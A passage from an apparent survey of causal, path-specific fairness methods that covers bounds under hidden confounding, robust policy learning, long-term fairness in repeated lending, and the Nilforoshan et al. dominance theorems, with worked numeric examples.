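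For a tolerance τ, a predictor is certainly fair if the whole interval between the bounds lies between −τ and τ, and certainly unfair if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the data do not determine whether it is fair. In simulated data without hidden common causes, the true path effect was 0.179. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.26 and 0.27, which were too wide to determine fairness at a tolerance of 0.1. The new bounds were 0.177 and 0.184, both above the tolerance, so they established discrimination.

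On the Adult data, the paper bounded the attribute's total effect, rather than a path-specific effect, in eight groups of people. With the same tolerance, the earlier method determined whether the effect was within the limit for four groups, and the new method for five.

The results were much weaker in a second simulation with a hidden common cause, where Wu and colleagues bounded the path effect for four types of individual. All four intervals contained the true value, but each was exactly 1 wide. For example, one ran from −0.45 to 0.55 when the true effect was 0.15. An interval would be this wide if the counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. With such bounds, the cautious rule would reject every predictor at a tolerance of 0.1, and the lenient rule would accept every predictor.

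The method measures unfairness but does not train a fair predictor. The paper proposes training one as future work by solving a nested problem, in which an inner step finds the largest effect consistent with the data and an outer step adjusts the predictions to reduce both that effect and the prediction error. This would be a version of the cautious rule.

### How many people an effect touches

Some constraints, such as the individual-level limit of Chikahara and colleagues, restrict the number of people affected rather than the average effect. The average effect, even if known exactly, does not determine this number.

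Suppose a firm would accept 50 per cent of applicants in one version and 40 per cent in the other. The average effect is 10 percentage points. If nobody gains an offer from the change, only the 10 per cent of applicants who lose one are affected. But 50 per cent could lose an offer while another 40 per cent gain one, in which case 90 per cent are affected.

Chikahara and colleagues use as a penalty an upper limit equal to twice the value for independent decisions. Here that is 2 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1, so the limit excludes no possible value. For acceptance rates p₀ and p₁, the exact maximum is the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁. When both rates are 5 per cent, the exact maximum is 10 per cent, while the limit used in the penalty is 19 per cent.

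Information about applicants can narrow the range far more than a better formula. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, and the firm accepts all of them in one version and 80 per cent of them in the other, and never accepts anyone else. The overall rates are still 50 and 40 per cent, but the only people affected are the fifth of qualified applicants who lose an offer, which is exactly 10 per cent of all applicants. A limit based only on the overall rates does not use this information and pushes the classifier toward giving everyone the same decision.

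The reported accuracies are consistent with such a push. On the Adult data, accuracy was 83.2 per cent without a constraint, 81.2 per cent with a constraint on the average effect and 75.2 per cent with the individual-level penalty. About three quarters of the people in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the classifier with the individual-level penalty. On German credit data, accuracy fell less, from 81 to 75 per cent.

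When hidden common causes make the acceptance rates uncertain, Chikahara and colleagues replace each rate in the penalty with whichever of its bounds makes the penalty larger. If the rates are between 0.4 and 0.6 in one version and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other, the limit is 2 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.44. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative until training brings it below 1.

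*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) separates harm from benefit by bounding the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off through its direct path, through its indirect path and overall. In the firm's case, between 10 and 50 per cent of applicants lose an offer. The paper computes the narrowest possible bounds within groups of similar people and averages them, which uses information like that in the example with qualified applicants. Even a randomized trial can only bound these shares. The method estimates harm but does not choose a policy.

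### Training against the worst hidden confounding

If unrestricted hidden causes make the bounds too wide, an analyst can assume a limit on their strength. A *sensitivity model* sets this limit with a parameter Γ, where Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding and larger values permit more. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses such a model to bound the path effects of a sensitive attribute. Its Γ limits how much hidden traits can differ between people who have the attribute and those who would have it under random assignment. If half of the population has the attribute, Γ = 2 allows a hidden trait to be up to a third more or a third less common among people who have it than it would be under random assignment.

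The bounds apply to the attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect through a mediator, and a "spurious" effect. The spurious effect arises because background characteristics are associated with both the attribute and the outcome, so it does not follow a causal path from the attribute.

Existing sensitivity models cannot handle an outcome under two values of the attribute at once. The method therefore rewrites each effect as a combination of terms that involve only one value, plus terms that the data identify. It then bounds each uncertain term and combines the bounds. During training, the predictor itself determines the outcome, so only the distribution of the mediator remains uncertain.

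Training minimizes prediction error while keeping both bounds of each effect within a chosen threshold of zero. This applies the cautious rule to a predictor. The table shows each bound averaged over five runs on simulated data with strong hidden confounding of the direct effect.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
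| Constraint that assumes no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Adding any constraint produced most of the improvement in the indirect effect. Guarding against the worst case mattered more for the direct effect, although the runs with the ordinary constraint varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders from a survey of American inmates, with race as the sensitive attribute and the prisoner's history as the mediator. The unconstrained model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the constrained model predicted similar lengths for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data. The survey includes only people who went to prison, so selection could link race to hidden traits, as Fawkes and colleagues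 describe. A large enough Γ would allow for some of this selection, but the analyst has to choose Γ.

The guarantee depends on the choice of Γ. In the simulations, the intervals contained the true effects only if Γ was large enough, and the data are not enough to determine how large that is. A common way to choose Γ is to leave out each observed characteristic in turn and see how much the estimates change, assuming that no hidden factor matters more than the most important observed one.

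### Learning policies from bounds

A separate literature is about learning decision rules when the data only bound a relevant quantity, usually the policy's value or a risk rather than an effect along a path.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, choose the policy with the best worst-case value, or the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. A parameter limits how much hidden factors can change the odds that a person in the data received the treatment. In data on an American job-training program, a standard method recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for more confounding, their method became selective and favored people with more education but lower earlier earnings. For Head Start, a preschool program, the standard method enrolled no children, while their method gave priority to children with low family incomes and less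 educated mothers, so allowing for confounding does not always reduce the number of people treated.

The same approach extends to several treatments and to sequences of decisions. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) finds that the learned rules are close to the best possible one when the bounds are narrow and become more conservative as the bounds widen. Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study a simulator of sepsis treatment in which a fifth of patients have diabetes that the records do not show. For each recorded course of treatment, their method finds the policy with the best worst-case result. Rewards range from −10 for death to 10 for discharge. For diabetic patients, the estimated worst-case improvement over the recorded treatment was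 3.4, and the actual improvement was 7.4. For the other patients, the estimate was −0.5 and the actual improvement was 5.0. These averages come from only ten cases per group and vary widely, but they suggest that a policy can be good even when its guaranteed value is far below its actual value.

*Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) puts the uncertain quantity in the constraint, so its method is the closest to a cautious cap. The method minimizes the share of all patients who do not recover, subject to a limit on the *treatment risk*, which is the share of treated patients who do not recover. The paper limits this risk because these patients suffer side effects without benefit.

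The method also accounts for sampling error. It uses one part of the data to learn a list of policies, each for a different nominal limit. It uses the other part to compute an upper confidence limit for each policy's worst-case risk. It then tests the policies in order, starting with the strictest nominal limit, and stops at the first one that fails. The method can select a policy that is too risky only if the first such policy on the list passes its test, so if each test has an error rate of 10 per cent, the chance of selecting one is at most 10 per cent.

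In 1,000 simulated data sets, hidden factors changed the odds of treatment by up to a factor of 2. When the method allowed for this, the treatment risk stayed within the limit as often as intended, but more patients in the whole population failed to recover. When the method assumed no hidden factors, it failed to control the risk. In data on 4,218 American pupils, the treatment was a small class and the bad outcome was a test score at or below the median. A strict limit led to a rule that gave nobody a small class, which is equivalent to falling back on the reference action.

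Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, require each new policy to have a survival rate at least as high as that of a benchmark, such as current practice. The benchmark itself meets this requirement, so a solution always exists. The utility is the average outcome among patients who would survive with or without treatment. The data only bound it, because nobody can tell which treated survivors would also have survived without treatment. Among the permitted policies, the method picks the one with the best worst-case utility relative to the benchmark.

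They applied this to mechanical ventilation for 1,429 patients with severe sepsis. With a benchmark that ventilates each patient with probability 0.3, the learned policy made a definite decision for 89 patients and kept the benchmark probability for the other 1,340. Even in the worst case, the estimated share of patients whose organ function did not deteriorate was 2.7 percentage points higher than under the benchmark.

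The methods differ in what they bound and in what they learn.

| Method | Quantity that the data only bound | Path effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Effect of an attribute along chosen paths | Yes | Bounds |
| Chikahara and colleagues | Share of people affected along forbidden paths | Yes | Predictor |
| Schröder and colleagues | Direct, indirect and spurious effects | Yes, except the spurious effect | Predictor |
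| *Path-specific harm decomposition* | Share of people harmed through each path | Yes | Bounds |
| Jin and colleagues | Total value, or improvement over a baseline | No | Policy |
| Lally and colleagues | Value of a sequence of decisions | No | Policy |
| Ek and Zachariah | Share of treated people who do not benefit | No | Policy |
| Huang and Jiang | Average outcome among certain survivors | No | Policy |

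None of these methods learns a policy under a cap on a path effect that the data only bound, but they can be combined to do so. When variables take only a few values, the effect of a policy is linear in the policy's probabilities and, for any given policy, linear in the unknown shares of response types. Duality, a standard result about linear programs, converts the requirement that the largest possible effect be at most ε into ordinary linear constraints. The cautious rule then becomes a single linear program, although a large one if variables have many causes. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (Ben-Michael, 2025) provides estimators for bounds that come from a linear program at each value of the background characteristics, and extends them to policies whose value is uncertain. It could supply much of the statistical theory.

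A benchmark could also provide the missing fallback for sensitive attributes. A policy maker could require that the forbidden effect on outcomes be no larger than under current practice, instead of setting an absolute cap. The two effects would have to be compared within each causal model compatible with the data. If the effect under current practice is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, a rule that demanded an upper bound below 0.1 would reject even current practice. But a new policy that reduces the effect by at least 0.05 in every compatible model is an improvement, even if the two intervals overlap. Current practice always passes this within-model test, so it can serve as the fallback. However, a policy could pass and still leave a large forbidden effect, because the test only compares it with current practice.

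## Constraints when decisions repeat and people respond (from 2022)

The methods described so far assume that a policy doesn't change the population it applies to. But when a bank lends to someone this year, it changes what her finances will be when she next applies. A new lending policy therefore changes the population in which the bank has to measure the policy's forbidden effect.

Suppose a high credit score is 10 points above a low one, and 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B have a high score. Group A's average is then 4 points higher. The bank lends only to people with high scores, and each loan raises the borrower's score by 5 points. This policy ignores group membership, yet a year later the gap is 6 points, because more people in group A got loans. If the bank had limited the gap to 5 points and checked it on the old records, the policy would have passed.

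Researchers call this dependence *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary fairness constraints do not account for this dependence. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a lending model from 2018 in which requiring equal approval rates could raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

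### A causal graph unrolled over time

*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) uses a causal graph that repeats each variable at every time step. Let S be the sensitive attribute, X₁, X₂, … an applicant's finances over time and A₁, A₂, … a bank's decisions. S affects the initial finances and may affect every decision. Each decision also depends on current finances, and the decision and current finances both affect finances at the next step. Deploying a policy π means using π for every decision in place of the mechanism that produced the recorded decisions.

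They define two kinds of unfairness as effects along different paths. The short-term effect runs directly from S to the decision at a given step, or through features that serve as proxies for S. The long-term effect runs from S through the initial finances, and then through later decisions and finances, to the final decision. With two steps, the chance of final approval when S = 1 acts along the long-term paths only is

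Σ P(x₁ | S = 1) × π(a₁ | x₁, S = 0) × P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × π(approve | x₂, S = 0),

summed over x₁, a₁ and x₂. These applicants have the initial finances of group 1, but the policy treats them as members of group 0. Subtracting the same sum with S = 0 in the first factor gives the long-term effect. In some graphs with more features, the long-term paths form a kite, and the data then only bound this effect.

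For a single decision, the effect was linear in the policy's probabilities. When decisions repeat, those probabilities multiply each other, which makes a limit on the effect much harder to impose. Hu and Zhang therefore replace the limits with penalties. They minimize a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the amounts by which the two effects exceed their thresholds.

Training starts with a policy fitted to the records. The algorithm then simulates the population this policy would create, fits a new policy using the simulated data, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Only the two fairness terms use the simulated data. The prediction loss always uses the original records, so the method doesn't account for prediction errors on the population the policy would create.

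Retraining converges if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the population responds weakly enough to policy changes. Hu and Zhang's upper bound on the strength of this response grows with the number of steps, so the condition is harder to guarantee over longer periods. They acknowledge that the condition may be hard to meet in practice. In their simulations, training converged as long as decisions had a reasonably small influence on finances.

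Convergence produces a *stable* policy, which is the best response to the population it creates. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this from an *optimal* policy, which has the lowest loss after accounting for its effect on the population. If strict lending keeps people poor, it remains the best response, even if generous lending would make the same people reliable borrowers. Both policies could then be stable, and a strict bank that kept retraining on its own results might never discover the generous one.

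Hu and Zhang tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants. The table gives the results at the fifth and last step.

| Policy | Accuracy | Short-term effect | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.917 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| Equal approval rates | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.481 |
| Equal approval rates among qualified people | 0.814 | 0.020 | 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

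Both ordinary constraints increased the long-term effect, one only slightly. In a second simulation, which started from Taiwanese credit card data, the new method lowered the final long-term effect from 0.433 to 0.003, but it also lowered accuracy from 0.816 to 0.687.

These tests favored the method because it had access to the true rule for how finances change. The simulation also adds 1.0 to one group's finances at each step and only 0.2 to the other's, whatever the bank decides, so some of the growth in the long-term effect under the other policies comes from this assumption rather than from their decisions.

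Both constraints apply to decisions, so a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of a loan would satisfy them, no matter how unequal the groups' finances remained.

### Closing a gap without using the attribute

In *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) set the more ambitious goal of eliminating the attribute's effect on people's finances at a later time T. They measure the remaining effect by the distance between the two groups' distributions of finances.

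The attribute affects later finances through the bank's decisions and also along paths that bypass the bank, because people who start with less money tend to have less later. A new policy can change only the effect through decisions, so it can remove the total effect only by making that effect equal and opposite to the one that bypasses the bank. But a ban on any direct effect of the attribute on decisions limits how large this opposite effect can be. Hu and colleagues conclude that removing the total effect can conflict with banning the direct one. They argue this from the graph and leave a theory of when both are achievable to future work.

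The example with credit scores shows how the conflict can arise. The effect that bypasses the bank is 4 points.

| Policy | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Effect through decisions | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to high scores only | 70% | 30% | +2 | 6 |
| Lend to everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| Lend to low scores only | 30% | 70% | −2 | 2 |
| Lend to all of group B and a fifth of group A | 20% | 100% | −4 | 0 |

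Only the last policy closes the gap, and it uses group membership directly. Without that information, the bank can make the lending rates differ by at most 40 percentage points, but closing the gap in one year requires a difference of 80.

But a policy can sometimes satisfy both requirements. If a loan raised a score by 10 points instead of 5, lending only to people with low scores would give everybody the same score. Whether a policy can satisfy both depends on how strongly decisions affect people and how closely the permitted features are related to the attribute. This example ignores that lending to people with low scores also leads to more defaults.

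*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) supports the concern. It finds that when people respond to the stakes of a classification, using their responses to make groups more alike implicitly relies on treating the groups differently.

Hu and colleagues balance the two goals against prediction loss in a weighted sum, which leaves the conflict between them unresolved. They train a neural network to generate realistic histories of finances and decisions, then train the policy on histories it generates under that policy. In simulations, their method was about as fair as the 2022 method or fairer, without access to the true rule for how finances change. But the same network generated the test data, so the test would not reveal errors that the network had made during training.

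### Direct and delayed effects of a policy

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) defines fairness by how much people gain while a policy is in force, rather than where they end up. The *qualification gain* g(x, x') measures the improvement when someone moves from state x to state x'. The total gain from moving from x to x' and then to x'' must equal the gain from moving directly from x to x''. V(x) is the expected total gain for someone who starts in state x, and a policy is fair in the long term if the average of V is the same for both values of the attribute.

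To explain a difference between the groups, they compare the real policy π with two hypothetical ones. One is "never treat", which refuses every loan. The other is a mixture, where people move between states as they would under π, but the gain counted at each step is the one they would have had if refused a loan at that step. Its value satisfies

V_mix(x) = Σ P(x' | x, refuse, s) × g(x, x') + Σ π(a | x, s) × P(x' | x, a, s) × V_mix(x'),

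where the first sum runs over the next states x' and the second over x' and the actions a. The value of the real policy then splits into three parts:

V_π = (V_π − V_mix) + (V_mix − V_never) + V_never.

The first bracket is the direct effect of the policy's decisions on gains. The second is the delayed effect, which arises because earlier decisions move people to states where they gain more or less even without a loan. Lear and Zhang call the last term spurious because the policy doesn't contribute to it, though the attribute may still cause the groups to differ in this term.

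Suppose a score of 0 stays at 0 without a loan, while any higher score rises by 1 each year. A loan adds 1 more point. People in group 0 start with a score of 0, and people in group 1 start at 1. If the bank lends to everyone for two years, group 0's score goes from 0 to 1 to 3, and group 1's goes from 1 to 3 to 5.

| Part of the gain | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 2 | 0 |
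| Delayed | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Spurious | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The delayed part for group 0 comes from the first loan, which raises people to a score of 1, where scores rise by themselves. So under the mixture, people in this group gain nothing in the first year and 1 point in the second.

The calculation requires only the policy π and the transition probabilities, meaning how often people in each state move to each other state after a loan or a refusal. These determine how often π brings people to a given state and how much people in that state gain on average if refused. Because gains add up over time, multiplying these two quantities and summing the products is enough. The calculation avoids the cross-world assumption because it does not need the joint distribution of one person's outcomes with and without a loan.

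However, the state has to include everything that affects both past and future changes. For instance, people who have reached a high score may be thriftier than average. If the records omit thrift, the transition probabilities would then depend on how people reached their score. The records must also contain both loans and refusals for each group in every state that the policy can lead to. Finally, interpreting a difference between groups as an effect of the attribute requires the assumption about selection that Fawkes and colleagues questioned.

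At each step, the direct part is the probability of a loan multiplied by the loan's *benefit*, the additional gain compared with a refusal. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim proposed a related rule, *benefit fairness*, under which people who would benefit equally must have the same chance of treatment. If the distribution of benefits across the states people reach is the same in both groups, benefit fairness makes the direct difference zero.

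Benefit fairness may still leave a difference in total gains. In the example, every loan has a benefit of 1, so benefit fairness requires the same loan probability q for everyone. The expected total gain is then 2 + 2q in group 1 and 3q in group 0, a difference of 2 − q, which is at least 1. Lending only to people with scores below 2 would equalize the gains at 3 points each without using group membership. But group 1 would get no loan in the second year, although it would benefit as much as group 0. Group 1 would also finish a point ahead, because equal gains preserve the initial gap. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a version that includes differences in starting qualifications.

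The methods were tested in a simulated bank where a credit score rises by 1 after repayment and falls by 1 after default. The score can also drift up or down for reasons unrelated to loans. The gain function uses the cube of the score, so a one-point rise counts for more at higher scores. Before rescaling, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 7 and a rise from 4 to 5 as 61. The measured disparity therefore depends heavily on what happens to people with high scores.

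The policies came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions through trial and error. Both versions of Lear and Zhang's method, one with a term for benefit fairness and one without, reduced the difference in gains more than three existing methods did. Training reduced the direct part of the difference more than the delayed part. Adding the benefit fairness term reduced the direct part further but tended to lower the bank's profit.

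This pattern is plausible because changing a loan decision changes the direct part immediately, whereas the delayed part depends on the situations people are in after many earlier decisions. The total difference can therefore shrink without the policy's delayed effects becoming more equal.

### Penalties and limits

Lear and Zhang's training objective is

expected profit − β₁ × (change in the policy since the last update) − β₂ × C²,

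where C is the difference in expected gains between the groups. The second term keeps each update small, and the third penalizes unfairness. Nothing in the objective requires C to stay below a limit.

A squared penalty usually reduces the difference without eliminating it. Suppose that near zero, each unit of C raises profit by 4. With β₂ = 10, training maximizes 4C − 10C², which peaks at C = 0.2. Doubling β₂ halves C to 0.1, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. Keeping C within 0.05 would require a weight of at least 40, and the bank could calculate that weight in advance only if it knew how much profit each unit of C added. If the bank set a hard limit instead, the optimizer would have to find a weight that keeps C within it.

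A low penalty also leaves other quantities uncontrolled. Differences of opposite sign can cancel within C, between years or between the direct and delayed parts. The algorithm estimates C from a sample of simulated histories, so the true value may be larger. Hu and Zhang similarly warn that their own penalties may produce a policy less fair than the user required.

One remedy is to adjust the weight during training. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier that rises while a disparity remains and falls once it disappears. The simulated lender serves a population of 24,000 based on the Adult census data. People apply more often if their group is richer or has recently received more loans, and the learning algorithm takes these responses into account.

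| Objective | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 |
| Profit and equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants | 7.4 | 1,087 |
| Profit and equal average wealth | 4.9 | 47 |

The lender soon met the requirement on approval rates. The multiplier then fell to its minimum, and the lender behaved almost as if it cared only about profit. Men started out richer and applied about four times as often, so equal approval rates did not stop the wealth gap from growing. This supports the 2022 finding that fairness in each decision does not ensure fairness in the long run.

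Penalizing the wealth gap itself nearly closed it but reduced profit by a third. An ordinary learning algorithm with the same penalty did much worse. The gap averaged 745 and varied widely between runs, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. But the simulation assumes that borrowers who default lose nothing, so additional loans can never make the poorer group worse off, unlike in Lear and Zhang's simulation.

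A multiplier or hard limit helps little if the lender measures the wrong quantity. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a bank that must lend to people to learn whether they would repay. The bank wants equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. If it calculates these rates only from people whose repayment outcomes it knows, everyone counted has been approved, so the measured disparity is always zero.

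In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, three existing fairness methods aimed for a disparity of at most 0.05 but produced 0.30, 0.37 and 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a policy that only maximized profit. The method that produced 0.41 was designed for constrained problems, so replacing a penalty with a limit would not have helped. One of the other methods reduced the disparity to 0.05 when it was given the missing outcomes. Their own method achieved 0.03 without those outcomes by predicting them and encouraging the bank to accept a wider range of applicants, which makes the predictions more reliable.

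In a simulation of admissions to a course that prepares students for an exam, no method met the limit. The lowest disparity in students' chances of passing was 0.12, even with access to the missing outcomes, because those chances depended mostly on students' starting points and on changes the school did not control. Hu and colleagues had predicted that decisions might have too little influence to offset the paths that bypass them.

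Choosing a penalty's weight from old records can also lead to a poor choice. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare policies after each has changed its own population once. They find conditions under which a policy with a small weight on fairness is worse for the lender than one with a larger weight, and no fairer.

Loans near the break-even point cost the lender almost nothing in the first round. Suppose a loan earns 1 if repaid and loses 4 otherwise, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 80 per cent. If an applicant with that probability repays, her probability rises to 85 per cent, and a second loan to her is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next application and loses nothing more. Approving her first application therefore adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to expected profit in the next round.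 A larger weight on fairness leads the lender to approve more such applicants in the disadvantaged group, but a lender who planned two rounds ahead would want to approve them in either group, even without a fairness penalty.

The result also depends on how the lender's loss is defined. If the loss is the number of prediction errors, it can fall when some borrowers default, because their scores drop and they become easier to classify as bad risks. A policy can then look better for the lender after deployment even though it has made some borrowers less creditworthy.

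## What path constraints cost (from 2022)

A constraint can only lower the best value a policy can reach, so anyone who adopts one expects some loss. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raised a more serious objection. They proved that when a policy is chosen under causal fairness constraints, there is almost always an alternative that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer, including those who care most about the disadvantaged group. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

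### A college that sees only race and test scores

In the example, a college has a limited number of places. Race (A) affects educational opportunities (E), which affect an applicant's preparation (M) and test score (T). Preparation also affects the score and whether a student graduates. The college sees only race and the score. It may accept that race influences its decision (D) through preparation, but want to forbid the path A → E → T → D, which may reflect access to test coaching.

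A policy satisfies *path-specific fairness* in their sense if, for each race a',

E[D(Π, a') | W] = E[D | W].

Here D(Π, a') is the decision an applicant would get if race were a' along only the forbidden paths Π, and W is some set of the applicant's features. The equality must hold exactly at every value of W. If Π contains every path from race to the decision and W contains everything the college sees, the condition is counterfactual fairness.

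The utility of admitting an applicant is the chance that the applicant would graduate, plus λ, the value of diversity, if the applicant belongs to the minority group. Stakeholders may disagree about λ, but it cannot be negative.

### How the constraint leads to a lottery

When W contains everything the college sees, the only policy in this example that satisfies the constraint gives every applicant the same chance of admission.

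To see why, suppose scores are only high or low, and that majority applicants with high scores have the best chance of admission. If their race were different, some would still have high scores and others would have low ones, so their chance must equal an average of the chances of minority applicants with high and low scores. Neither of those two chances can exceed the best chance, so both must equal it. The chance for majority applicants with low scores is also an average of these two, so it is the same.

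The argument works only if changing race could turn any test score into any other. More generally, a fair policy can use only features that the forbidden paths leave unchanged. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if the college also recorded age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. If the college could measure preparation directly, it could admit by preparation, because the forbidden path bypasses it. That would also produce the most graduates, so the constraint would have no downside for someone who cares only about graduation.

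They simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the minority group, competing for 50,000 places. With λ = 1/4, the best policy under either counterfactual fairness or the path constraint was the lottery. Under the simulation's equations, a lottery admits about 16,700 minority applicants, and about 31,000 of all admitted students graduate. Admitting the top half of each group by test score would admit just as many minority applicants, and roughly 38,000 students would graduate. Moving 300 of those places from the majority to the minority would give the college more diversity than the lottery and about 7,000 more graduates.

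### Dominance in almost every population

A second theorem covers constraints that condition on fewer features. It concerns stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, but may value diversity differently. For almost every population, any policy that satisfies the constraint is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that all of these stakeholders would prefer another policy that stays within the same number of places.

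If there are three possible scores, for example, each population corresponds to a point in a triangle, and "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero area. A population drawn at random from the triangle then has zero probability of being an exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalization of this idea to continuous features.

The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must admit everyone above some threshold in each group. Otherwise, the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, and every stakeholder would approve. With two groups, the number of places and the fairness condition at one value of W together determine the two thresholds. The condition at a second value of W can then hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break it.

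This reasoning does not depend on causality. The paper proves a similar result for *equalized odds*, which requires equal decision rates across groups among people with the same outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) extends the criticism to common fairness criteria.

### Averages, tolerances and predictable effects

The path-specific part of the second theorem requires at least two values of W at which both groups occur. When the constraint limits the average effect in the whole population, as in Nabi and Shpitser's work, W has only one value. Nilforoshan and colleagues write that policies under such constraints are typically still dominated, but their theorem establishes this only for constraints that condition on features.

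In their own simulation, admitting the top half of each group gives both groups the same admission rate. Race has no hidden common causes with other variables in the simulation, so its average effect on admission is zero under this policy. No other policy dominates this one, and it is the best choice for a stakeholder with a λ of about 0.2, which is roughly the difference between the groups in the chance of graduating at the two cutoffs. Yet it violates counterfactual fairness, because some applicants would get a different decision if their race were different. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that counterfactual fairness amounts to equal rates across groups, and this policy is a counterexample to that claim.

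The theorems do not cover limits with a tolerance either. The proof relies on a tiny change in the population breaking an equality, but a policy with an effect of 3 percentage points would stay within a cap of 5 after such a change. Some undominated policy may therefore satisfy the cap across a range of similar populations. Whether one does depends on the size of the cap, and a tight cap can still rule out every undominated policy.

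The exact constraint is very sensitive to small variations between people. In the simulation, belonging to the majority rather than the minority raises a person's score by 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2. The variation comes from one term in the equation for the score, the product of opportunities and preparation. Without that term, the difference would be exactly 8 points for everyone, so the college could set its thresholds 8 points apart, admit the top half of each group and satisfy counterfactual fairness exactly. With the term, the college can satisfy the constraint only by using a lottery, even though changing applicants' race would reverse the top-half policy's decision for only about 3 per cent of them.

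Nilforoshan and colleagues mention the exception for constant differences but expect race to affect scores in more complex ways. The methods that Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 and 2026 avoid the lottery by assuming that a person's actual features determine their counterfactual ones. The second theorem excludes populations where this holds, because it requires the utilities of a person's actual and counterfactual features to have a joint density. How much utility a policy loses under exact counterfactual fairness can therefore depend on an assumption that we cannot test with data.

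Neither theorem concerns caps on an action's own effects. In the coaching app, replacing the guilt message with the exercise plan leaves the operator 1.5 worse off but benefits a user who does not want to depend on the app, so the constraint does not make everyone worse off.

### If the route itself is wrong

The stakeholders in these theorems care only about who gets a place. The theorems do not refute the constraint for someone who holds that race must not influence admission through test coaching, even if allowing it would produce more graduates and more diversity. But they imply that applying the constraint exactly to each applicant could mean ignoring test scores altogether. The theorems also leave out people who would not rank applicants of the same race by their chances of graduating, for instance those who would favor applicants from poor schools.

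The theorems are a much stronger argument against adopting a constraint to help a disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that a college with this aim should include diversity in its utility function and maximize that function without a fairness constraint. They acknowledge that the college would have to estimate the consequences of its decisions and find out what people value.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, also criticize common fairness definitions from the standpoint of consequentialism, roughly the view that only outcomes matter. But they add that uncertainty, subjectivity and the difficulty of combining different people's interests can make this view impractical as a way to choose. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) finds that causal criteria, including path-specific ones, can favor policies that seem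 unfair even when the sensitive attribute has no effect on the decision. As its title suggests, it tries to improve the utility function.

If the app's operator leaves users' dependence out of the utility function, or gives it too little weight, an unconstrained optimizer will send the guilt message. A constraint can guard against this mistake, a benefit that the dominance theorems don't cover.

### The price of each path

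A decision maker who still wants a constraint may need to know which paths would reduce performance most if blocked. This loss can also matter legally. In American employment law, "business necessity" may allow an employer to use a feature that is a proxy for race or sex, so it is relevant how much performance would fall without the feature. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025) measures this loss for predictors.

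Let Ŷ_S be the most accurate predictor that removes the attribute's effects along the paths in S and keeps its effects along all other paths the same as in the actual outcome. The second requirement stops the predictor from exaggerating a permitted effect to make up for a forbidden one. The *path-specific excess loss* of going from S to a larger set S' is

E[L(Ŷ_S', Y)] − E[L(Ŷ_S, Y)],

where L is the prediction loss. If an analyst removes one path after another, the intermediate losses cancel, and the steps add up to the total cost of removing them all.

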